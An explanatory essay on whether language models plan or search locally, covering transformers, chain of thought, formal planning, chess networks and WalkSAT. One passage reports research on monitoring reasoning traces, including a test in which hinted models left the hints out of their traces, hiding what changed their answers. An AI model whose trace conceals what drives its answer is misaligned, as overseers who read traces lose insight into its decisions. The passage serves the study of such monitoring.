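# Do Language Models Plan, or Search Locally Through Learned Patterns?

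## How a language model produces its reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Since 2024, developers have trained some of these programs to write out long reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models now solve problems that seem to need planning. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It did so in one attempt, according to the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

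Hardly anyone disputes results like that, but people disagree about how the models produce them. The models might look ahead to where their choices lead, reason from the evidence roughly as a rational agent would, or make one plausible move after another from patterns they have learned. Much of the disagreement depends on technical details of how the models work.

### From text to the next token

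Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process tokens in a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into each position's vector, and a second operation then transforms each vector separately. After the top layer, the network uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run of this process, from the text so far to those probabilities.

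A formula called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. If token *v* has score *s(v)*, its probability is exp(*s(v)*) divided by the sum of exp(*s(u)*) over all tokens *u*. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program then either draws a token at random with those probabilities, which is called sampling, or takes the most probable one. Only sampling involves chance. The forward pass is deterministic, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, so the same text always gives the same probabilities. With sampling, two runs on the same question can still diverge at a single token, and everything later builds on the token drawn.

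A language model adds each token it generates to the end of the text, then begins the next forward pass. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning of language models as nothing more than this loop of repeated next-token prediction. The same loop produces the answer and the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its answer.

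### Why written steps help

A language model uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question is. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers, so each token it writes comes from 64 rounds of processing. A longer text requires more work per pass, because attention has more positions to draw on, but the model does that extra work in parallel. The number of steps in a pass that can each build on the previous one therefore has a fixed limit.

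According to results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, a transformer with realistic numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems in a class named TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰, given as an example in *Let Me Think!* (2025), is deciding from a list of links between points whether any route connects two of them. This is planning in its simplest form if the points are situations and the links are moves. Nobody has proved that the problem lies outside TC⁰, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, though most theorists believe it is.

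By writing out its reasoning, a language model can carry out more dependent steps than a single pass allows. Inside a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it can return to lower layers only through the written text. Each sampled token is fed back in at the first layer, so a result that took all 64 layers to compute can become an input to the next pass. A trace of 1,000 tokens therefore permits a chain of dependent steps up to about 1,000 times as long as one pass does. Korbak and colleagues describe the trace as a form of working memory.

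Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, by writing *T* tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a logic circuit of *T* gates can. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, their upper limit on what the network can compute is the same as with no written steps. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition splits into parts that a network can handle in parallel, and shallow networks can do it without written steps. The other three tasks, which include composing a long sequence of permutations, seem to be serial by nature. On these, networks without written steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while networks with written steps succeeded with a modest number of layers.

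The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Measurements on ordinary models are consistent with the theorems, however. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models on 800 arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps each. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 39.9% of them when limited to 32 tokens and 93.8% when it had room to write out its working. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the same change raised its score from 94.5% to 95.2%. This second comparison is weak evidence because the model had little room to improve and may have seen the questions in training. The models also date from 2024 and had no special training in reasoning. Still, the 39.9% score shows that the model can do a fair amount of multi-step arithmetic within its layers, with almost no writing.

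The amount of reasoning a model can do without written steps is changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links improvements in this ability to better pretraining and to some changes of architecture. One such change is to send the vectors through the same layers several times before the network produces a token, which adds serial steps without producing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses this method.

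### The stages of training

Having models write out their reasoning steps began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Users found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt included worked examples or just the words "think step by step". OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model to write out such steps by default. Developers build such models in three stages, and *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) traces how those stages developed.

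In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights so that it gives a high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. In instruction tuning, they continue training on examples of requests and good replies, so that the model answers a question when it might otherwise have added more questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely.

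Researchers disagree about how much this last stage adds to what the model learned in pretraining. In its pure form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so, as Korbak and colleagues note, the only pressure on the trace is to help produce a correct answer. The model gets no credit for writing a trace that describes its computation accurately or that a person can follow.

### Where planning could happen

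Planning means choosing an action by evaluating the future states it leads to. In a system built on a language model, this could happen in three places.

Planning could also happen in the vectors inside the forward pass, with no written steps, which is called latent planning. For example, a model writing a rhymed couplet might represent a line's closing rhyme before it produces the line's first word. The limit on serial steps in each pass constrains how elaborate such a plan can be, but attention lets later passes draw on what the network has already computed at earlier positions.

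Planning could happen in the reasoning trace. Traces often contain passages that look like planning, in which the model follows one approach for a few steps, then drops it and tries another. Li and colleagues' survey of reasoning models lists "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively" among the typical phrases. Only an experiment can show whether the text about a later step affects the model's choice.

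Planning could also happen in a scaffold, the software around a model that calls it many times and gives it tools, memory or other copies of itself. A scaffold can prompt the model for several possible moves, have each resulting position scored, and use the scores to evaluate the first move. The whole system then plans, even if the model only proposes moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which works with the automated proof checker Lean, is one of many systems that wrap a model in conventional software. Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher on AI planning at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that such software is one straightforward reason the best systems work.

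Whether a language model plans may depend on whether the question is about a single forward pass, a long reasoning trace, or a scaffolded system. A network that does no planning in any single pass could still plan over a long trace, and a scaffolded system's success is poor evidence about the model alone. People who say "the AI planned" often don't specify which of these they mean.

### What the disagreement is about

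On the planning account, a language model represents the states that its possible actions would lead to and evaluates them. It then chooses an action based on those evaluations.

According to the rational inference account, the model's conclusions and choices come close to those of an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses the option with the best expected result. This account describes how well the output fits the evidence, and several quite different mechanisms could produce that fit.

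According to the local search account, the model uses patterns from its training data to produce a plausible next step from its reasoning so far. Reinforcement learning has adjusted which steps it produces, so that sequences of them reach correct answers more often.

The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine do not divide neatly along these lines, but they disagree about what the reasoning text is for. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that training models to write traces improves their accuracy, but that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and a lot of it is useless. Experiments support the two sceptical points. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the steps in the traces of open reasoning models had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions,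 and that removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of accuracy on a formal reasoning task. A group at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace.

The result with dots is compatible with the argument about serial steps. A dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Each dot adds a position, which lets the network compute more in parallel but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. The experiment shows that extra tokens can help even when they are meaningless, but it gives no reason to expect dots to be enough for a task that needs a long chain of intermediate results.

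Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the reasoning trace adds text to the context that makes a correct continuation more probable, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling this text "thinking" misleads users and produces questionable research.

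Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view, saying that the model behind the unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would". Bubeck also rejects the best-known negative result, from an Apple paper called *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable complexity and found that their accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain point. The models' reasoning traces lengthened as the puzzles got harder, then shortened, even though the models had tokens to spare. Bubeck attributes this to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

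Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Much of the sceptical evidence comes from smaller, open models, and everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that it may not apply to the strongest ones. The two sides are therefore, to some extent, discussing different models.

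Whether models plan or search locally affects how far to trust them with problems unlike those in their training. If a model works out the consequences of its choices by some general method, its performance should hold up on an unfamiliar problem as long as it has the rules right, whereas a model that relies on learned moves should falter where those moves stop fitting. Mitchell expresses this kind of worry: "You want the right answer for the right reason", including in fields where no checker can catch a mistake. The question also affects whether reading a trace reveals how a model decides. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring traces for signs of intended misbehaviour, arguing that sufficiently hard tasks force some of the reasoning into the text, but they warn that traces are incomplete. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes a test in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped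 hints towards wrong answers into multiple-choice questions. The hints swayed the models, but the traces frequently left them out, in which case someone reading the trace would have missed what changed the answer.

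## What counts as planning

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, have an exact definition of a planning problem and algorithms that indisputably plan. These make it possible to ask precisely whether a language model does the same thing.

### Planning problems

In its simplest form, where nothing happens by chance, a planning problem has five parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function γ, a starting state *s₀* and a set of goal states *G*. The transition function gives the state γ(*s*, *a*) that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, and is undefined where the rules forbid the action. A plan is a sequence of actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan executable if the rules allow each action when it comes up, and valid if it also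 ends in a goal state.

Planning researchers usually write a state as a set of facts in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). An action has preconditions, which must be among the current facts, and effects, which delete some facts and add others. *GenePlan* (2026) writes the result of taking action *a* in state *s* as *s′* = (*s* \ eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ eff⁺(*a*), where eff⁻(*a*) is the set of facts the action makes false and eff⁺(*a*) is the set it makes true.

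The standard toy example is Blocksworld, in which an agent stacks blocks on a table. The agent can move one block at a time, either to the table or onto another block. Both the block it moves and any block it stacks on must have nothing on top. Suppose that blocks A and B are on the table and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Moving C to the table has two preconditions: C is on A, and nothing is on C. The move deletes the fact "C is on A" and adds "C is on the table" and "nothing is on A".

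### Choosing by looking ahead

A planning algorithm generates possible futures, evaluates the states in them, passes those values back to the earlier choices, and picks the action with the best value. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) treats how to select actions and how to back up values as two of the design decisions behind any such algorithm.

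In Blocksworld, a natural value for a state is *d*(*s*), the smallest number of moves from *s* to the goal. For a goal state it is 0. For any other state, *d*(*s*) = 1 + min *d*(γ(*s*, *a*)), where the minimum runs over the legal actions. The formula carries the value of each state back to the state before it. The three-block problem has three legal first moves:

| First move | Parts of the goal true afterwards | Fewest further moves to the goal |
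|---|---|---|
| B onto C | 1 | 4 |
| C onto B | 0 | 3 |
| C onto the table | 0 | 2 |

A greedy agent that counts how many parts of the goal are true would put B onto C. This choice is myopic, meaning that the agent evaluates only the immediate result of each option. It leaves A at the bottom of a tower when A has to end up at the top. The only legal move is then to take B off again, which restores the starting position. The greedy move therefore turns a three-move problem into a five-move one. An agent that applied the same greedy rule at every step would put B back onto C and never finish.

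Moving C to the table makes no part of the goal true, but two more moves then reach the goal, B onto C and A onto B, so *d* is 2. Backing up the three values gives *d*(*s₀*) = 1 + min(4, 3, 2) = 3, and the planner chooses to move C to the table.

Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten have nearly 59 million. On larger problems, planners therefore explore only some possible futures and estimate the value of the rest. This still counts as planning, even when poor estimates lead to bad plans.

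### Valid plans, represented futures and causes of choice

Someone who says a system plans may mean that its output is a valid plan, that it represents future states, or that its evaluation of future states causes its choice. People often merge these claims because all of them are true of a planning algorithm. In other systems, some can be true without the others.

Anyone who has the rules can check whether a plan is valid without looking inside the system that produced it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define planning by this behaviour, and check each action against a formal model that isn't given to the language model. Their test is stricter than a success rate, because a run can reach the goal after an illegal move. Validity may be all that matters to a user who only wants plans that work. But a system could produce a valid plan by copying, by following a fixed rule or by luck.

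A system can also represent the future without acting on it. The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Leela normally searches through future positions, but its policy network can also play alone, giving every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version does not. They replaced the network's activations at one square with activations from a slightly altered position. The swap cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average when made at the square where the player's second move would land, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. It had far less effect at most other squares. A simple classifier also predicted the second move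 from the activations with 92% accuracy.

Leela's policy network represents a future move, and that representation affects the move it makes now. But Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play, so their results don't show whether the network compares that line with alternatives.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the same network already favours the winning move but the final output is a different move. The signs of lookahead are present in these positions too. Leela also has a separate output that predicts the winner, and in 97% of the puzzles it rates the position after the winning move above the one after the move Leela plays. Most of the winning moves involve a sacrifice, and the late layers are biased towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations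 to counter this bias, the network played the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The network had represented the right future, but its move was determined by a general bias towards safety.

In the strict sense used from here on, a system plans only if its evaluation of future states causes its choice. An experimenter can test for this by changing how the system evaluates a future state, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the choice changes. Tests of latent planning in language models apply a related standard. The 2025 paper *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, for example, requires that the model's activations encode a future token and that this token influence the text before it.

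Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to applying the strict sense in full. For them, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They examined a small network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network was not given an explicit model of the game, but simple classifiers could predict from its activations which way it would later push the boxes. In one level, the route decoded from the activations first followed a short path that could not work, then changed to a longer one that could. By editing the activations, Bush and colleagues could make the agent form and carry out a different plan, which shows that its plans affect what it does. The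 evidence that it evaluates its plans is the weakest part of the case, since it rests on examples like the change of route.

### Three hard cases

An agent could look up each move in a table that lists the best move for every arrangement of three blocks. It would always reach the goal in the fewest moves, but it would not be planning, because it represents no future and evaluates nothing. Whoever filled in the table may have planned. If the goal changes to a tower with C on B and B on A, a planner can work out new moves from the same rules, but this agent still has only the moves for the old goal.

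An agent with a table of the values *d*(*s*) is a subtler case. It could try each legal move, look up the value of the resulting state and choose the lowest. This method is myopic, since the agent never considers anything beyond the next state, yet it chooses perfectly. Greedy play failed in the example above because counting the true parts of the goal is a poor way to score a state, and an agent with good enough scores doesn't need to look further ahead.

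Some chess networks work much like this, except that they learn the scores. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 15.3 billion estimates of move quality from the chess engine Stockfish. The network scores each legal move in one forward pass, without explicit search, and the program plays the move with the highest score. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

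Memory of past positions cannot explain this result, because almost every game soon reaches a position that the network has never seen. The network also solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from a position in the training data. It was still clearly weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. These results do not settle whether the network plans. Although it runs without a search program, it might look ahead within its layers, as Leela's network seems to do in some positions, or it might recognise patterns that tend to go with good moves.

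A person who bakes a cake from a memorised recipe carries out a valid plan and may picture the finished cake throughout. But they don't use that picture to choose the steps, so they aren't planning them. They may have planned earlier, when they chose a cake to suit their dinner guests, and may have to plan again if there are no eggs. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular decision involved planning than whether a person or program is a planner.

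An observer may not be able to tell from a good answer alone whether it came from reasoning or memory. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. When the question was new, interviewers may have learned something from it about how candidates reason, but now they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions.

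### Direct optimisation and amortised policies

These cases differ partly in when the optimisation happens. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation works out an answer when a problem comes up, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. Amortised optimisation learns from a set of problems and solutions, then applies what it has learned to new problems. The result is an amortised policy, a mapping from situations to actions that reproduces the results of earlier search without repeating it.

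A direct optimiser in state *s* explores the consequences of possible actions to find the action *a* that maximises *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking *a* in *s*. An amortised optimiser first chooses the parameters φ of a function *f* so that, over many training examples, *f*(*sᵢ*; φ) comes as close as possible to the known solution *aᵢ*. For a new state *s*, it just computes *f*(*s*; φ). The name comes from accounting, because the large effort of collecting solutions is spread over many later answers that each take little computation.

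A tree search can keep improving its chess move given only the rules and enough computing time. An amortised policy needs millions of games to learn from, and how well it handles an unfamiliar problem depends on how well that learning generalises. Many strong systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned networks suggest moves and estimate the value of positions, and a tree search uses both to look ahead and choose a move.

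Knowing how a policy was trained doesn't settle whether it plans. Training could produce an amortised policy that does some direct optimisation, if searching is the best way to reproduce the results of search. Millidge raises this possibility but expects the fixed length of a forward pass to make a powerful internal optimiser difficult to build. Leela's policy network is a small example. It is an amortised policy, because its developers trained it to match the choices of a tree search, and Jenner and colleagues found lookahead inside it.

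Some people argue that human planning is also a collection of separate, socially learned habits, with no general planning ability underneath. A teenager may compare universities because that is what people do in the last year of school, without thinking much about where each choice leads. If this is right, a language model that has learned planning habits from human text may be closer to people than the contrast between planning and imitation suggests.

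According to the cognitive science research that Millidge describes, people act almost entirely on learned responses when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, but can plan with a model of the situation when a task is new and hard. The strict definition does not depend on where a habit came from. Someone taught to compare the consequences of their options is planning whenever the comparison determines what they do. The same is true of a language model that learned the procedure from text, but if it writes out a comparison that doesn't affect its choice, it is only imitating how planners talk.

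### The 2024 argument that language models cannot plan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against planning in language models. It argues that such models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, and proposes pairing them with external checkers. The paper appeared before OpenAI released o1, and its evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but its premises still come up in arguments about newer models.

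One argument against planning starts from the premise that language models do approximate retrieval, which Kambhampati still says of reasoning models. In his account, a language model mixes familiar material into new combinations and can't reliably recall anything exactly, unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored. The main evidence came from tests that replaced the meaningful names in a problem but kept its structure. This change doesn't affect standard planning programs, but GPT-4 went from solving about a third of Blocksworld problems to almost none. On this view, training a model on solved planning problems would not help the case for planning, because it only turns planning into retrieval from memory.

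The obfuscation result shows that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar names, but not which part of the task failed. A system that gets the effects of actions wrong will produce bad plans however well it searches. *What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo often got these effects wrong even with ordinary names. It correctly predicted the state that a series of actions would lead to 69% of the time.

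"Retrieval" is also ambiguous, since a model could retrieve a stored answer or a procedure. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes models' reasoning to knowledge of procedures. A model that retrieves a procedure for comparing possible futures and carries it out is planning. And as Leela's network shows, a model trained on the results of search can learn more than the results themselves.

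Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that a language model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it spends roughly constant time on each token. They asked readers to imagine asking a model, yes or no, whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No general method can guarantee an answer to every such question in finite time, yet the model would reply as quickly as it does to an easy question.

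This is a good argument against unlimited search in a single forward pass, but it doesn't rule out limited planning. A three-block problem has 13 states, and Leela's network has only 15 layers. The argument is also weak once a model writes a reasoning trace. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that transformers whose traces may grow polynomially with the length of the input can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Finding a route to the goal is in P if the problem lists all its states and moves. Sokoban is probably not in P, because it is among the hardest problems in a class that most theorists believe is larger than P. If so, no conventional planner can solve every level in polynomial time either.

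Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated the reply about written steps, and answered in a footnote that asking for such steps, or training on them, changes the nature of the original prompt or training. That boundary was reasonable when users had to request the steps, but became much less natural when developers began training models to write long traces by default.

The remaining premise is that models cannot reliably check their own work. In the group's graph-colouring experiments, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own attempts lowered its score, because it rejected correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. People had hoped that self-criticism would improve a model's plans, since checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, but *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that this difference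 should not matter to a system that only retrieves.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got a very different result with models from October 2024. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the preconditions and effects of each action and told it to check its plan one action at a time, verifying the preconditions and working out the next state. If it found a mistake, it tried again with the failed plan and the criticism in its prompt. Accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3% without an external checker. Accuracy reached only 32.8% on a hard set of delivery problems, and a smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld. But the gains are large enough to rule out a general claim that language models cannot check plans.

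Poor self-checking would be weak evidence against planning in the strict sense. A system that bases its choices on faulty evaluations still plans, but does so badly and cannot guarantee a correct plan. Kambhampati and colleagues wanted such guarantees, which is sensible for many uses but more than planning requires.

Their distinction between planning knowledge and an executable plan has held up better. A model may know the usual steps for organising a wedding and still fail to combine them so that none interferes with another. The three-block problem is a small example of this difficulty. Putting B on C takes one move and putting A on B takes two, but an agent that completes either half of the goal first has to undo it to achieve the other. In the group's experiments, models guessed executable plans more often when the researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with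 one another.

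## What counts as stochastic local search

A program can solve hard problems without looking ahead by starting with a guess and making small changes until it finds a solution. Computer scientists call this stochastic local search when the changes are partly random. On the local search account, a language model does much the same in its reasoning trace, using changes it learned from text.

### The parts of a local search

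Hoos and Stützle's *Stochastic Local Search* describes all stochastic local search algorithms in terms of the same few parts. A candidate is a possible answer, which may be wrong or incomplete. Its neighbourhood is the set of candidates the algorithm can reach from it in one step. An evaluation function scores candidates and gives actual solutions the best possible scores. A step function gives the probability of moving to each neighbour. The algorithm also needs a way to choose its first candidate and a rule for when to stop.

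Given the current candidate *s* and the algorithm's memory *m*, step(*s*, *m*) is a probability distribution over what comes next. Any record of earlier steps has to be in *m*. Hoos and Stützle describe this memory as limited, and many local search algorithms have none.

A step function can ignore the scores and move to any neighbour with equal probability, which is a random walk. Or it can accept only moves that improve the score, which is hill-climbing, but then the search gets stuck when no neighbour is better. Most useful algorithms combine the two. All of these algorithms are myopic because they never consider where a neighbour might lead, though randomness partly makes up for this.

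### WalkSAT on three clauses

The classic test problem is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Given a list of clauses such as "a or not b", the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. A candidate assigns a value to every variable, a move flips one variable, and the score is the number of false clauses.

*A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems* (Selman, Levesque and Mitchell, 1992) introduced GSAT. It starts with a random assignment of true or false to each variable, then repeatedly flips the variable that leaves the fewest clauses false. WalkSAT, a later algorithm, picks a false clause at random and flips one of its variables. It chooses a variable it can flip without making any true clause false, if there is one. Otherwise, with a fixed probability, it flips a random variable from the clause, and the rest of the time it flips the one that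 makes the fewest true clauses false. Both algorithms restart from a new random assignment if they haven't made every clause true after a set number of flips.

A search for values that satisfy the clauses "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c" might start with all three variables false. Only "a or b" is then false. Flipping b makes all three clauses true, which solves the problem. Flipping a also fixes "a or b", but it makes "not a or c" false. Flipping c then solves the problem.

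WalkSAT always flips b here, because flipping b makes no true clause false. An algorithm flips a only if it sometimes takes a pure random-walk step, which flips a randomly chosen variable from a false clause. *On the Run-time Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms for SAT* (Hoos, 1999) describes a version of GSAT that takes such steps with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, it flips a first in a quarter of runs.

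An algorithm that never makes a move that looks worse can get stuck permanently. Hoos gives an example with ten clauses and five variables, in which the solutions are the 8 of 32 possible assignments where x₁ and x₂ are both true. If both start out false, only one clause is unsatisfied, and flipping either variable alone raises that number to two. GSAT therefore keeps flipping the other three variables, which leaves the number at one, and never reaches a solution. An algorithm that looked two flips ahead would find one immediately, but GSAT looks only one flip ahead. A random-walk step has a two-in-three chance of flipping x₁ or x₂, after which one greedy step reaches a solution.

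*Noise Strategies for Improving Local Search* (Selman, Kautz and Cohen, 1994) compared several ways to escape such traps. Mixing in random-walk steps worked better than the alternatives, including simulated annealing, which accepts bad moves less often as the search goes on.

### No guarantee and no proof

A systematic search goes through the possibilities in a way that guarantees finding a solution if one exists. For the three-clause problem, it could try all eight assignments in order. A local search may visit the same assignment many times and never reach others.

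Hoos proved a weaker guarantee for algorithms that always have at least some fixed chance *p* of taking a random-walk step. If a solution exists, the probability that they find one approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Any false clause must contain at least one variable whose value differs from its value in the solution, because otherwise the clause would be false in the solution too. A random-walk step can therefore always bring the search one flip closer to the solution. With *n* variables, *k* clauses and at most *l* variables in a clause, the chance of making all the right flips in a row is at least (*p*/*kl*)ⁿ.

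For the three-clause problem with *p* = 1/2, the bound is a 1 in 1,728 chance of success for every three flips, although the algorithm solves the problem on its first flip at least three-quarters of the time. On a formula with hundreds of variables, the bound is too small to help predict how long a search will take. Hoos could not prove the same result for the original WalkSAT, which never takes a random step when it can make a flip that breaks no satisfied clause. Some later variants can loop forever unless they restart.

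Local search also cannot show that a problem has no solution. Suppose a and b must now have the same value, which takes two more clauses. No assignment makes all five clauses true, and a systematic search can establish this by trying all eight. WalkSAT keeps flipping until it reaches its limit, then reports that it found no solution. It would report the same thing if a solution existed but its flips had not reached it.

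In 1999, Hoos counted local search algorithms among the most powerful for large, hard SAT problems, and on some kinds of problem they beat the best systematic algorithms. Hoos and Stützle recommend local search when a reasonably good answer is needed quickly, and systematic search when a proof is needed. Local search can also produce valid plans, because a candidate can be a sequence of actions. The claim that a language model searches locally is therefore about its method and doesn't settle how good its answers will be.

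### A reasoning trace as a local search

The parts of a local search correspond to parts of a reasoning trace:

| Part of the search | WalkSAT | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A true or false value for every variable | The current attempt at an answer |
| Neighbourhood | Assignments one flip away | Revisions that the model is likely to write next |
| Evaluation | The number of false clauses | The model's own check of its attempt |
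| Random step | A random variable from a false clause | An unlikely token that sampling happens to draw |
| Restart | New random values for every variable | "Wait, let me try something else" |
| Stopping | No false clauses, or no flips left | A final answer, or no tokens left |

One example comes from the 24 Game, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. With 12, 13, 2 and 8, one answer is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) includes a trace in which a model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19, then tried other combinations and repeatedly returned to the same sum before it found a correct answer. Each expression is a candidate, a change of sign or order is a move, and calculating the total is the evaluation.

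Reasoning models revise their attempts in different ways. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) compared traces from several early reasoning models on the same mathematics problem. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to attempt a whole solution. If that failed, it tried a different approach and seldom went back to branch from a particular step. In the paper's example, it solved the problem and then wrote a second solution from scratch. QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, behaved similarly, and both look a lot like a search that restarts.

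OpenAI's o1 was messier. It jumped between lines of thought, often returned to the same points and repeated its steps. Xiang and colleagues thought this resembled a written record of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising branches. They suggested that o1's training included examples of search, but they didn't claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. All these observations come from a handful of successful traces, so they are better evidence that different styles exist than of how common each one is.

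### Where the comparison breaks down

WalkSAT stores only its current assignment, while a language model can attend to everything it has written, including every failed attempt and the reason it failed. The model still fits the definition if the whole trace counts as the memory *m*, but with unlimited memory the definition covers almost any search. It even covers systematic search, since an algorithm that stores every candidate it has tried can make sure to try each one once. The local search account is a specific claim only if the model's next move depends mostly on its current attempt and little on the rest of its history.

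Some experiments suggest that models can use this history. Xiang and colleagues review work in which researchers trained models on several wrong solutions followed by a correct one. The trained models did better when they wrote full solutions one after another, with the earlier ones in view, than when they wrote the same number independently, so seeing earlier attempts gave them an advantage over fresh restarts. But a model may not use the history it has access to. In another of Lu and colleagues' 24 Game traces, a model alternated between the same two expressions 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

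The moves also differ. WalkSAT's programmers fixed its neighbourhood in advance, and its random steps do not depend on what the problem is about. A language model draws its next move from a learned proposal distribution that depends on the problem and all the text so far. Further training can improve this distribution. If it became good enough, the model would write a correct solution on the first attempt with almost no search, like the amortised chess networks that play strong moves without a search program.

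*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats each paragraph break in a trace as a decision point, where an opening word such as "wait" or "alternatively" sets the direction of the next step. When a larger model wrote only the first token of each step and a smaller model wrote the rest, average accuracy rose by 6.2%, though the larger model supplied just 2.9% of the tokens. The small models' own opening words did better than words picked at random, but some random sequences led to answers that were both shorter and more accurate.

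Ling and colleagues conclude that models write one step at a time, without foresight. Their experiment shows that small models often choose poor directions. It can't show that the larger model looks ahead, because a model with better habits but no foresight would also choose better opening words.

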